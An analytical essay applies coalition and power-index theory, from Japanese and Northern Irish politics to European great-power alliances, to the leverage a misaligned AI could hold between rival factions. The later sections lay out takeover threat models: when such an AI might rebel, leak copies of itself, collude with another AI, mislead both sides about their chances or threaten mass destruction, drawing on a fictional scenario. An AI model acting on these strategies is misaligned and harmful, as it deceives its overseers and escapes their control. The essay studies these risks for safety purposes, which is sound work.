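Komeito's history shows how much a higher threshold can help a small party. In December 2012 the LDP won 294 of the 480 lower-house seats, when a majority took 241, and Komeito won 31. Komeito was therefore a null player in any ordinary vote. But the opposition controlled the upper house, and overriding it took 320 lower-house votes, which the LDP lacked alone but had with Komeito, for a total of 325. Komeito entered the government, held the ministry in charge of land and transport until it left in 2025, and obtained a lower rate of consumption tax on food. Its power in those years should be judged by the override quota.

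The DUP had no comparable position at Westminster, but it had one in Belfast, because Northern Ireland's government cannot operate unless the largest unionist party takes part. The DUP walked out in February 2022 in protest at the sea border and stayed out for two years. In that time London renegotiated the arrangements with the European Union, promised further changes to the checks on goods, and offered £3.3 billion to a restored government, but the sea border remained. The DUP won these concessions through its veto in Belfast. Its eight votes in the Commons made no difference, since members approved part of the new arrangements by 515 to 29 in March 2023, with the DUP among the 29.

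A larger party may also keep a partner because it expects to need one later. Majorities shrink, and a party that has thrown out its ally may struggle to win it back. This extends the argument from an uncertain margin to the next election. The explanation is hard to test because leaders who keep a partner for this reason rarely say so.

Komeito could offer the LDP something more definite, which was its supporters' votes. Many of these supporters belonged to a well-organised Buddhist movement, and they voted for LDP candidates in districts where Komeito did not stand. This helped produce the majorities that made Komeito's own seats unnecessary. The value of such support depends entirely on how much the larger party thinks it matters. In the February 2026 election, Komeito's voters were on the other side, in a joint party with the Constitutional Democrats, and the LDP won more seats than ever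 before.

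## Third parties between rival states

The step model can apply to states at war as well as to parties in a parliament. A party that loses its pivotal vote still keeps its seats, and the rules still define a majority, whereas states at war have neither guarantee. But if the stronger side always wins, any group with more than half of the total strength can defeat everyone else, so the quota is one half even without a written rule.

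### Caplow's eight orderings

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow published a theory of coalitions among three parties. He assumed that each party wants to control the others, that the stronger of two parties controls the weaker, and that allies add their strengths. He described six orderings of strength and added two more in 1959. The examples below come from *Temporary Coalitions in the Process of Coalition Formation* (Preston, 1964), and the predictions come from *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978).

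| Strengths of A, B, C | A compared with B and C together | Alliances Caplow expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Weaker | Any pair |
| 3, 2, 2 | Weaker | B and C |
| 1, 2, 2 | Weaker | A with either of the others |
| 4, 3, 2 | Weaker | C with either of the others |
| 3, 2, 1 | Equal | A with either of the others |
| 4, 2, 2 | Equal | A with either of the others |
| 3, 1, 1 | Stronger | None |
| 4, 2, 1 | Stronger | None |

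Rivals compete for the weakest party in two of these cases, (1, 2, 2) and (4, 3, 2). These correspond to the 48–48 and 49–47 splits in the contest for 100 votes, in which the third player had 4 votes. The 50–46 split corresponds to (3, 2, 1), and the 51–45 split corresponds to (4, 2, 1), where nobody needs the weakest party.

While the rivals are close, Caplow's theory puts the weakest party in a better position than the power indices do. Shenoy shows why by counting how many others each party controls. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, and A and B ally, A controls both of the others and B controls only C, so A has two thirds of the control and B one third. If B allies with C instead, B has two thirds and C one third. B therefore gains by switching from A to C, because C is too weak to dominate it, and C gains as well. C gets one third with either partner, so its alliance with either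 can last.

Game theorists replied that three parties with weights of 4, 3 and 2 have equal power, since any two together can win. Preston describes an experiment by Kelley and Arrowood in which people played only this case, twenty times, and came closer to the game theorists' prediction in later games. Inexperience may therefore explain part of the weakest party's popularity.

The two approaches agree once A is stronger than the others combined. Caplow expected no alliance in that case, unless a weaker party found "some extraneous means of inducing A to join". The results of Vinacke and Arkoff's board games mostly matched his prediction.

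Preston thought this research had overlooked the fact that members of real alliances can leave. When an alliance succeeds, its members' positions change, and one may no longer need the other. He had forty groups of three play thirty games each with strengths of 4, 3 and 2, and let them break alliances, which they did in many games but not most. Players who allied with the weaker of their two opponents won more, yet most players started by choosing the stronger one, and those told to compete hard never changed their approach. Among states, a partner that no longer needs its ally may attack it as well as leave.

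### States that nobody needs

The political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook built a theory of the balance of power around this danger. They published it in 1986 and expanded it into a book with Gregory Rose in 1989. In the theory, each state has a resource that serves as both wealth and military strength. States want more of it but put survival first. According to the chapter *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability*, the only explicit rule is that any player can overcome a weaker one, so no court or treaty protects the loser.

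A state is "inessential", or a null player, if it cannot turn any losing coalition into a winning one. The theory predicts that the other states can eliminate it. A threatened state can normally defend itself by offering one of its attackers a better deal in a different winning coalition. An inessential state cannot make such an offer, because any coalition that could win with it could also win without it.

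In a system of four states with strengths of 3, 3, 3 and 1, the last is inessential. If two of the large states attack it and split its resources, they have 3.5 each and the third still has 3. No state has become dominant, so the third has little reason to intervene. The small state has no right to propose and loses everything, whereas the null player in the legislative bargaining model of the same game kept about a tenth of the prize because it could sometimes propose.

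Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, distinguishes two kinds of stability in this theory. A system is system-stable if every state can guarantee its survival, and resource-stable if every state can also keep what it has. Territory can therefore change hands in a system-stable world as long as no state disappears.

### Stopping at exactly half

A state with more than half of all resources can conquer everyone else. If it has exactly half, the others can prevent this by allying to match it, and they have a strong reason to do so because any further gain would make it unbeatable.

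Suppose A, B and C have 49, 47 and 4 units, and two of them plan to destroy the third. The attackers must divide the spoils so that each finishes with 50, because otherwise one could go on to conquer the other. The victim can break up the plan by giving one attacker just enough units to reach 50 without a war.

| Victim | The only safe division of the spoils | Cheapest transfer | Strengths afterwards |
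|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 to A, 3 to B | C gives A 1 unit | 50, 47, 3 |
| B | 1 to A, 46 to C | B gives A 1 unit | 50, 46, 4 |
| A | 3 to B, 46 to C | A gives B 3 units | 46, 50, 4 |

In the first row, A already has the most it could safely have gained from the war, so it has no reason to fight. If A later proposes a new attack on C, B has to refuse any plan that gives A even a fraction of a unit, because any gain would give A a majority. If B attacks C alone, A can join C against B and reach a majority by taking any amount. C has lost a quarter of its resources, but nobody can now profitably attack it.

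The weakest state, C, may therefore do best to strengthen the strongest, A. Raising A from 49 to 50 halves C's score on the power indices, but a state that puts survival first should accept that loss. However, C's safest point, with A at 50, is right next to its most dangerous one. At 51–45–4, A can conquer both of the others.

### The European powers before 1914

In *Great-power alliance formation, 1871–1914*, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) test the theory on the alliances that the European great powers made in that period. They warn that any abstract model of such events must conflict with reality to some extent. They calculate what different coalitions were worth to states concerned with keeping the system stable, and conclude that the actual alliances were consistent with these values.

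They also treated geography as part of the explanation, with Germany as the "central power" and Britain as the "balancer". Niou and Ordeshook (1987), in *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems*, had already argued that only particular countries, such as Britain, could be the balancer in a stable system. This is an important change to the simple model, in which a third party's location makes no difference, because a small state strong enough to tip the balance may be unable to get its army to the fighting.

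The theory explains less about who gained and who lost, since many distributions of resources are compatible with everyone's survival. Niou and colleagues, in *European conflict resolution, 1875–1914*, take up this question in another chapter of the book. They argue that great powers can stay stable without expanding at the expense of outsiders, because flexible alliances let them adjust resources among themselves. The dispute is hard to settle with evidence from this period, because the same powers were dividing up Africa and much of Asia.

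The book's final chapter, *Summary and conclusions*, says that the idea of stability arising from self-interest now has both a theoretical and an empirical foundation. The theoretical foundation is much stronger. The empirical test was fairly weak, since it showed only that alliances on one continent over 43 years were consistent with a calculation, and the period ended in a war that destroyed Austria-Hungary, one of the powers whose survival the theory was meant to explain. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), Niou and Ordeshook were more cautious. They claimed only that a balance of power keeps every state sovereign in at least one abstract world, which they compared to the frictionless planes of physics.

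The transfer of resources has even less support. Glenn Snyder (1991), in *Alliances, balance, and stability*, could find no case of a threatened state appeasing an aggressor until the aggressor held half the power in the system. Even France's surrender in 1940 did not bring Germany close to that point. Snyder adds that governments appease an aggressor to moderate its intentions, not to make it stronger. A simpler reason may be that no government can measure power well enough to stop a rival at exactly half, and a state that gives slightly too much will be conquered.

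### When the stronger side can lose

The main objection to the theory is that superior resources do not guarantee victory. Economists often model contests with a formula associated with Gordon Tullock, in which a side with strength x defeats a side with strength y with probability

$$\frac{x^m}{x^m+y^m}.$$

If m is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the strength. The larger m is, the more reliably the stronger side wins. The table shows how much more likely A is to win if C, which has 4 of the 100 units of strength, fights for A instead of B.

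| m | A 49, B 47 | A 51, B 45 | A 60, B 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 37 points | 28 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 98 points | 1.8 points | under 0.1 points |

At m = 100 the step is almost intact. At m = 10, C still has a good deal of influence after A has passed half, but that influence fades as A's lead grows. At m = 1 the step disappears, and C's influence equals its share of the resources however far ahead A is. The step view therefore holds only for contests in which small advantages are nearly always decisive, which is true of election counts but of few wars.

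Misjudging the rivals' strength makes a third party's loss of pivotal power less sudden, just as uncertainty about the margin does before an election. But no official count establishes the rivals' strength before a war, and the balance may still be disputed afterwards. Alexandroff, Rosecrance and Stein point out that some scholars blame the First World War on an imbalance of power, and others on power that was too evenly balanced.

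Whether Italy could tip the balance among the six European great powers depends on the figures used. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Italy produced 2.5% of the world's manufactures in both 1880 and 1900. If manufacturing is the measure of strength, Italy could not have turned any minority coalition into a majority in 1880. Britain, with 22.9%, could reach a majority of the six powers' combined output with any one of the other four but not with Italy, and those four together could outweigh Britain without Italy. By 1900 Germany's share had risen and Britain's had fallen, so Italy could complete a majority for Britain and France. An error of a point or two in the estimates could reverse either result, and measuring strength by armies or population would give different answers again. A government that relied on such a calculation might therefore misjudge whether an ally's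 support would be decisive.

Allies can also stay out of a war. Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but it declared itself neutral in August 1914 and joined the other side the following May in return for promises of territory. The theory assumes that every member of a coalition will fight, but one absence can change who is pivotal. If A's 51 units include 6 from an ally that stays out, A and B are level at 45 and C can decide the war.

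Neutrality also changes what the rivals want from C. At 49–47, A can beat B alone and needs C only to stay out, while B needs C to fight. A can presumably offer C less for its neutrality than B would have to offer for C's army. The power indices don't reflect this difference because they leave out abstention.

These objections are consistent with broader doubts about the balance of power. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) summarises a review of four books on the subject, which concluded that the stronger versions of the theory do not hold up against the arguments and evidence. The objections are still compatible with a weaker version of the step view. A third party usually matters less when one rival is far ahead, but there may be no identifiable point at which it stops mattering.

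### When the prize is survival

The Democratic Unionists lost their leverage over the British government in December 2019, but they kept eight seats and could hope for a closer result at the next election. A state that loses its pivotal position may not survive until the next contest. It therefore has good reason to act before one rival becomes too strong, even if that requires large sacrifices, whereas a small party can often wait. For C, this would usually mean helping B while the two together can still match A.

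Great powers used alliances to add weaker states' strength to their own. A weak neighbour can demand the most for its help when the rivals are evenly matched, but that is also when it is most likely to find itself in a war. *Dangerous balances, 1816–1989* (2002), a study of wars between great powers, found that the risky pairs were near-equals with nothing separating them.

Becoming inessential is less often fatal than the theory implies. The model assumes that war uses up no resources, which Snyder accepts as a simplification that leaves the theoretical results unchanged, but the assumption seems to matter for a very weak state. If A would use up 5 units conquering C, and C has only 4, A is better off leaving C alone, however little C could do to stop it. A weak state may also side openly with the strongest power, which is known as bandwagoning. Snyder mentions several East European states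 that did this with Germany in the 1930s. Bandwagoning can gain a weak state time, but a state that nobody needs can do little to hold its protector to the bargain.

Luxembourg was in this position long before it joined the EEC Council. The great powers had guaranteed its neutrality in 1867, and it had only a few hundred soldiers. Germany occupied it in 1914 and again in 1940, and both times it regained its independence because other countries defeated Germany.

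## What a tilting rivalry does to an AI's leverage

Suppose that two human factions, such as states, companies or wings of a government, both want help from a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people who build or use it. If one faction starts to pull ahead, the AI is in C's position, with two differences. Its weight can grow, and it might become much stronger within months, whereas Luxembourg could never have outgrown Germany. The factions may also be able to copy the AI, retrain it or switch it off.

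The most closely related works on AI discuss bargaining, war and coups but do not use a power index, so applying the three-player game to an AI is an inference from voting theory. It assumes that the AI can choose sides, that it would add the same weight c to either faction, and that the heavier side wins. "Weight" means whatever decides the contest, such as military strength or computing capacity.

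### Reasons to expect brief leverage

An AI that adds 4 units to either side has no power once the margin exceeds 4. If A leads 49–47 and its lead grows by half a unit a month, the AI has about four months to use its leverage.

The AI may lose its leverage even if the factions stay level, because a better AI replaces it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned AIs that plan strategically and hide their goals, but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. A successor might happen to share its goals, or reward it for past help, but the AI can't count on either. It could also try to train the successor to serve its goals, but it would have to do so in secret, and its own makers failed to train it to serve theirs even while working openly.

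Redwood concludes that developers could offer such an AI a deal. The AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research or report security holes, and in return a foundation would hold money for its benefit. Redwood calls this "kind of a coalitional game", in which the early AI can side with the humans or with a later AI. The humans have an advantage because they already exist and can negotiate openly. The rivals in this game are humanity and a future AI, so the early AI can bargain only until its successor arrives, whatever the margin between A and B. In Redwood's fictional example, the successor arrives after nine months.

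Other AIs can also compete with it now. Redwood notes that the maximum humans would offer one AI depends partly on whether they could make a deal with another. The next table shows how the Shapley–Shubik index changes when two equal AIs have 4 units each and the factions share the other 92.

| Weights of A, B | Smallest winning groups, apart from A with B | A | B | Each AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
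| 46, 46 | Either faction with both AIs | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 48, 44 | A with one AI, or B with both | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 50, 42 | A with one AI | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 51, 41 | A alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 48–44, a single AI with a weight of 8 would have an index of 1/3, twice that of each of the two AIs. In every row, its index would equal the two AIs' combined index, so by this measure the AIs lose no total power by being separate.

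The power index probably understates how much competition weakens the two AIs. At 46–46, each faction needs both AIs, so either AI can hold out for good terms. At 48–44, A needs only one and can make them compete, although each AI's index is still 1/6. In the Nottingham experiments, small players lost about half or more of their earnings when they had to compete to be a veto player's partner. Having two AIs instead of one also weakens the trailing faction, B, which has 1/3 of the power when it faces a single AI of weight 8 but only 1/6 when it has to win over two.

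Copies of one model count as a single player if they act together, and as substitutes if a faction can set them against one another. A faction can also use an open-weight model instead, which anyone can download and run without the maker's permission. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open-weight model was about as good at cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. Losing the best AI's help with cybersecurity would therefore set a faction back about half a year, which could decide a close contest but would hardly matter to a faction that was far ahead.

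### An AI that grows faster than the lead

At 52–44, an AI with 4 units is null. If it grows to 9 units while the factions stay the same, the total rises to 105 and a majority to 53. A has 52, and B and the AI together have 53, so the AI is pivotal again even though A's lead over B has not changed. The table shows what happens as the AI continues to grow.

| AI's weight | Who can win at 52–44 | AI's Shapley–Shubik index |
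|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | A alone | 0 |
| 8 | A with either of the others | 1/6 |
| 9–95 | Any two players | 1/3 |
| 96 | The AI with either faction | 2/3 |
| 97 or more | The AI alone | 1 |

Whether leverage lasts therefore depends on two rates of growth. Suppose the margin starts at m and grows by g a month, while the AI's weight starts at c and grows by h. If the AI is null at first but grows faster than the margin, it becomes pivotal after

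$$\frac{m-c}{h-g}\ \text{months}.$$

If the margin is 8 and grows by 1 a month, while the AI's weight is 4 and grows by 2, the AI's weight will match the margin in four months, when both reach 12. A faction that relied on today's power index would think it had escaped the AI's influence for good.

The long middle row is more worrying. The AI's index stays at 1/3 while its weight increases tenfold, and then two more units make it a dictator. Until its weight reaches 96, the two factions can still outweigh it by uniting. If they will never unite, nobody can form a majority without the AI once its weight reaches 8. The factions' willingness to cooperate may therefore matter more than the AI's weight.

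An AI that has left its makers' control may not grow at all, because training and running better models takes computing capacity that its owners still hold. The argument from growth is stronger for an AI that a faction is developing, but that faction can also choose to stop developing it.

### Small forces and hidden dependence

An AI may need far less than half of the total strength to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that controlling a fraction of a country's military might be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Forethought is mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power, so applying this to an AI with its own goals is an inference.

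The coups that Forethought describes resemble a poorly attended shareholders' meeting. If only 7 of the 100 units take part in the fighting, 4 are a majority. The AI therefore needs a way to keep the others out, for example by hacking their weapons or acting before they can respond. A lower quota would not necessarily help it. At a quota of 5, A and B could each win alone, and an AI with 4 units would be null. The AI would gain only if the quota fell to 4, its own weight. In the analysis by Zick and colleagues, too, a player's best quota is its own weight.

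The leading faction may also owe its lead to the AI. Forethought points out that even dictators now rely on soldiers, officials and workers, and that advanced AI could end this reliance. A leader who replaced these people would depend on the AI instead. Suppose A appears to lead by 52–44, but 10 of its 52 units are work the AI does, and the AI has 4 more units of its own. The true weights are then 42 for A, 44 for its rival and 14 for the AI, so the AI is pivotal, and A would trail by two units if the AI stopped working.

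This could happen without anyone noticing, because a measure of A's strength would normally include everything A uses. The argument is weaker if A can quickly replace the AI with another model, or if safeguards prevent the AI from withdrawing its work.

A small outsider can also gain strength by uniting other people's enemies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, according to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). The Spaniards were at most slightly more than 1% of their own side. They had better weapons, but Kokotajlo also credits their skill at finding allies who resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

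Critics objected that the conquests were mostly due to disease, above all smallpox, which killed much of the local population and disrupted its leadership. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew this qualification after reading three long histories. One of his other cases, the Portuguese commander Afonso, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 without help from plague. Afonso also relied on local allies, which supports the argument about diplomacy, but capturing ports is a much smaller task than conquering an empire. The objection still seems strong for Mexico, and Kokotajlo himself says that the cases prove nothing about AI.

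*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, provides more direct evidence that capable AIs bargain well, at least with one another. In more than 5,000 negotiation games, over 30 models divided items, bargained over treaties or agreed on a shared budget. More capable models increased the total gains but also took more from weaker opponents, and play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. Gaps in capability disrupted treaty bargaining less than the other two games, and letting a model reason for longer did not reliably improve its results. An AI with these skills might get a better deal than its power index implies while somebody needs its help, but the games don't show that skill could create such a need.

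### When the AI would act

An AI that expects to lose its leverage has a reason to use it early. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model of war to a conflict between AI and humanity. If the AI's chance of winning is p and war destroys a share d of everything at stake, the two sides can expect

$$p(1-d)\ \text{for the AI},\qquad (1-p)(1-d)\ \text{for humanity}.$$

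These add up to 1 − d, which is less than the whole, so some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. War can still break out if they disagree about p or cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

Shifts in power make bargains hard to trust, because the side that gains strength can later demand new terms. Goldstein mainly considers AIs whose growing strength gives humans a motive to strike first. When one human side pulls ahead of its rival, however, the AI may lose power instead.

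Suppose there is one prize this year and an equal one next year, and an AI can bargain for a third of each while the factions are level. If it rebels now, it has a 25% chance of taking both prizes, but the fighting destroys 20% of their value. Rebellion is worth 0.25 × 0.8 × 2, or 0.4 of a prize. If the AI expects the factions to stay level, bargaining is worth two thirds of a prize, so it waits. If it expects one faction to win outright before next year, it can bargain only for this year's third, and rebellion is the better choice.

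The leading faction could try to prevent this by promising the AI part of next year's prize, but it would have little reason to keep the promise once it could win alone. Redwood's proposed foundation might help because the AI would rely more on independent trustees than on the developer. The Democratic Unionists had a similar reason to ask for spending that a later government would find hard to take back.

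Goldstein cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational opponents can often avoid war through bargaining if power shifts continuously, but that sudden shifts are more dangerous. If this is right, the step view is more alarming than the gradual view, because an AI's bargaining position could hold until shortly before it disappeared. The AI would then have a strong reason to act just before one faction gained a majority.

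Uncertainty about the margin would make this decline more gradual, but it would also make the two sides more likely to disagree about who would win. Goldstein considers this especially likely with AI, because its capabilities are hard to measure and it has no record of past wars. Better measurement, which he recommends, would reduce the disagreement but could also show the AI exactly when its leverage was about to end.

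### A scenario with several AIs

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional story about an AI that acts before its position worsens. Three American companies are about a month apart, and China is more than six months behind. The leading company's AI, Agent-4, is misaligned and expects its makers to find out. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and the copy secretly allies with China's leading AI.

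The United States and China both shut Agent-4 down, and they lose relatively little because each has another AI. Agent-4 then spreads copies of itself across the internet and offers to help governments that fear American domination. The United States responds by offering other countries a substitute for Agent-4. They can have a share of its computing capacity and access to its own AI, Elara-3, if they accept inspections. More than a dozen governments refuse and start using Agent-4.

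Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over the world. They could improve their chances by gathering more resources, but America's greater computing capacity would soon put Elara-3 far ahead of them. They decide to provoke a crisis at once, and when it stops short of a world war, they offer Elara-3 a deal. Under the deal, humans would keep the Earth, the Chinese AI would get 50% of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 would get 25%, and Elara-3 would look after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

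The two misaligned AIs get their 75% by threatening mass destruction, which power indices do not measure. They would probably lose a war, so their leverage does not come from being pivotal. Goldstein's model gives an idea of how severe the threat would have to be. If the AIs have a 10% chance of winning, humanity can expect 0.9(1 − d) from a war, where d is the share of the stakes that the war destroys. Settling for 25% is worthwhile only if that payoff is below 0.25, so the war would have to destroy more than 72% of the stakes. The scenario makes the deal more plausible by assuming that Elara-3 and the humans it represents are risk-averse.

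A story cannot show that an AI would behave this way. Kokotajlo, who helped choose its events, found them a little too fast and too optimistic, and thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything. The scenario is still useful because it separates two motives that are easy to confuse. Agent-4 seeks out weaker governments because they need it most, and it hurries because the strongest government will soon no longer need to bargain with it.

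### Keeping the rivals level

An AI could also try to preserve its leverage by helping whichever faction is behind. At 52–44, an AI with 4 units would become pivotal again if it could move 3 units from A to B, making the split 49–47. Leaking a secret has less effect because A keeps what it had, so B would have to gain 5 units and reach 49 before it and the AI could outweigh A. Agent-4's leak goes further and puts China ahead of the United States within weeks, although Agent-4 wanted an ally and computing capacity, not a balance of power.

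Influencing what the factions believe might be easier. When one faction is well ahead, a third player benefits from uncertainty about the margin. An AI that advised both sides could therefore gain by overstating the weaker side's chances, and its advice would be hard to check if AI made up a large part of the balance of power.

But helping the weaker side is not always in the AI's interest. If the lead is too large for it to close, the AI would lose alongside B and would do better to make itself useful to A. An AI that mainly wants to avoid a shutdown might also prefer a strong protector to a balanced rivalry, as the weakest state in Niou and Ordeshook's theory may choose to strengthen the strongest. The greatest risk is that the factions find evidence that the AI has been manipulating both, which would give them a good reason to combine. At 49–47, they would together outweigh it by 96 to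 4.

The incentive to help the weaker side is strongest when the margin is slightly larger than the AI's weight. On the gradual view, the incentive extends over a wider range of margins, because a little help can improve the AI's chances even when nobody knows whether it will be enough. An AI that keeps some influence without being pivotal has less need to equalise the rivals.

### How close the real rivals are

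In late 2026, the leading American AI companies are close in capability, while the United States and China are much further apart. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, lists Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable first and Astra second on a different index, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) puts Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and finance.

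The ranking also depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared earlier models from the same two companies. OpenAI's model led 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering.

These scores are not weights, because they cannot be added together, and two companies that join forces do not become a company with a score of 330. Their computing capacity does add up, at least roughly. The analyst Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China and that American laboratories lead their Chinese counterparts by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also puts the possible gap between models at up to nine months.

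Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted and measured its cooling units, worked out how much power its buildings could use, and combined this with records of chip sales. They estimate that the site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, but Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least then. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total chip production will provide about one twenty-fifth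 as much computing capacity as Nvidia's.

The next table models each ratio as a contest that the side with more computing capacity always wins. The two rivals have 100 units between them, and the last column shows how much capacity a third player would need to make the weaker side win.

| Contest | Ratio | Rivals' units | Third player needs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 7 to 1 | 87.5 and 12.5 | 75 |
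| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 to 1 | 93.3 and 6.7 | 87 |
| Nvidia and Huawei | 25 to 1 | 96.2 and 3.8 | 92 |

On computing capacity alone, then, an AI that offered China its help would be a dummy player unless it brought six times as much capacity as China already had. It could matter a great deal to model quality, because a stolen copy of the best American model would immediately erase a lead of six to nine months. But the copy would not give China the computing capacity to stay level. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China likewise moves ahead after such a theft, and the United States narrowly regains its lead about a month later.

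The American companies are close enough for a third party's help to matter, but each has its own leading model. A misaligned AI that offered to help a rival company would be competing with that company's own AI. A close rivalry therefore may not give an AI leverage if the rivals have good substitutes for it.

### After one faction has won

If A can win without the AI and does not depend on it, the AI can no longer play the factions off against each other. On the step view, this source of danger ends at that point, while on the gradual view it fades as A's lead becomes larger and more certain.

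But the AI may keep some influence even when its help no longer decides the contest between A and B. If the winning faction is divided, with its chief executive at odds with the board or its president with the generals, the AI could become pivotal between them, as C could between two wings of A's party. The AI could also influence decisions by drafting the plans that others approve.

Forethought argues that a coup is significantly more likely if only one project develops the most advanced AI. The project's leaders would have abilities that nobody outside could match, and they might not need many human supporters. If they unknowingly used a misaligned AI, they might succeed in seizing power and then lose it to the AI. Their decisive lead over other humans would have left the AI with only one group to overthrow and fewer people in a position to object.

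A decisive lead could also make the leader more careful. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the companies in the close race spend 3% to 9% of their computing capacity on safety. After the government concentrates most of that capacity in one company, the share rises to 20%. Competition also has an advantage in the scenario, since several developers are more likely than one to produce at least one aligned AI, and tests by rivals can help expose a misaligned one.

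A lead therefore reduces the danger only if the leader uses it to depend less on the AI. If the leader feels safe and so gives the AI more work, the danger moves from the rivalry into the leader's own organisation. This seems the more likely outcome where the AI's work produced the lead.

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which in effect creates substitutes. Suppose A has 47 units of its own, B has 43, and A relies on an AI for the other 10. If that AI defects, B wins by 53 to 47. If two AIs supply 5 units each and only one defects, A still wins by 52 to 48. This protection depends on the AIs not acting together, but two misaligned AIs from rival countries do act together in the AI Futures Project's scenario.
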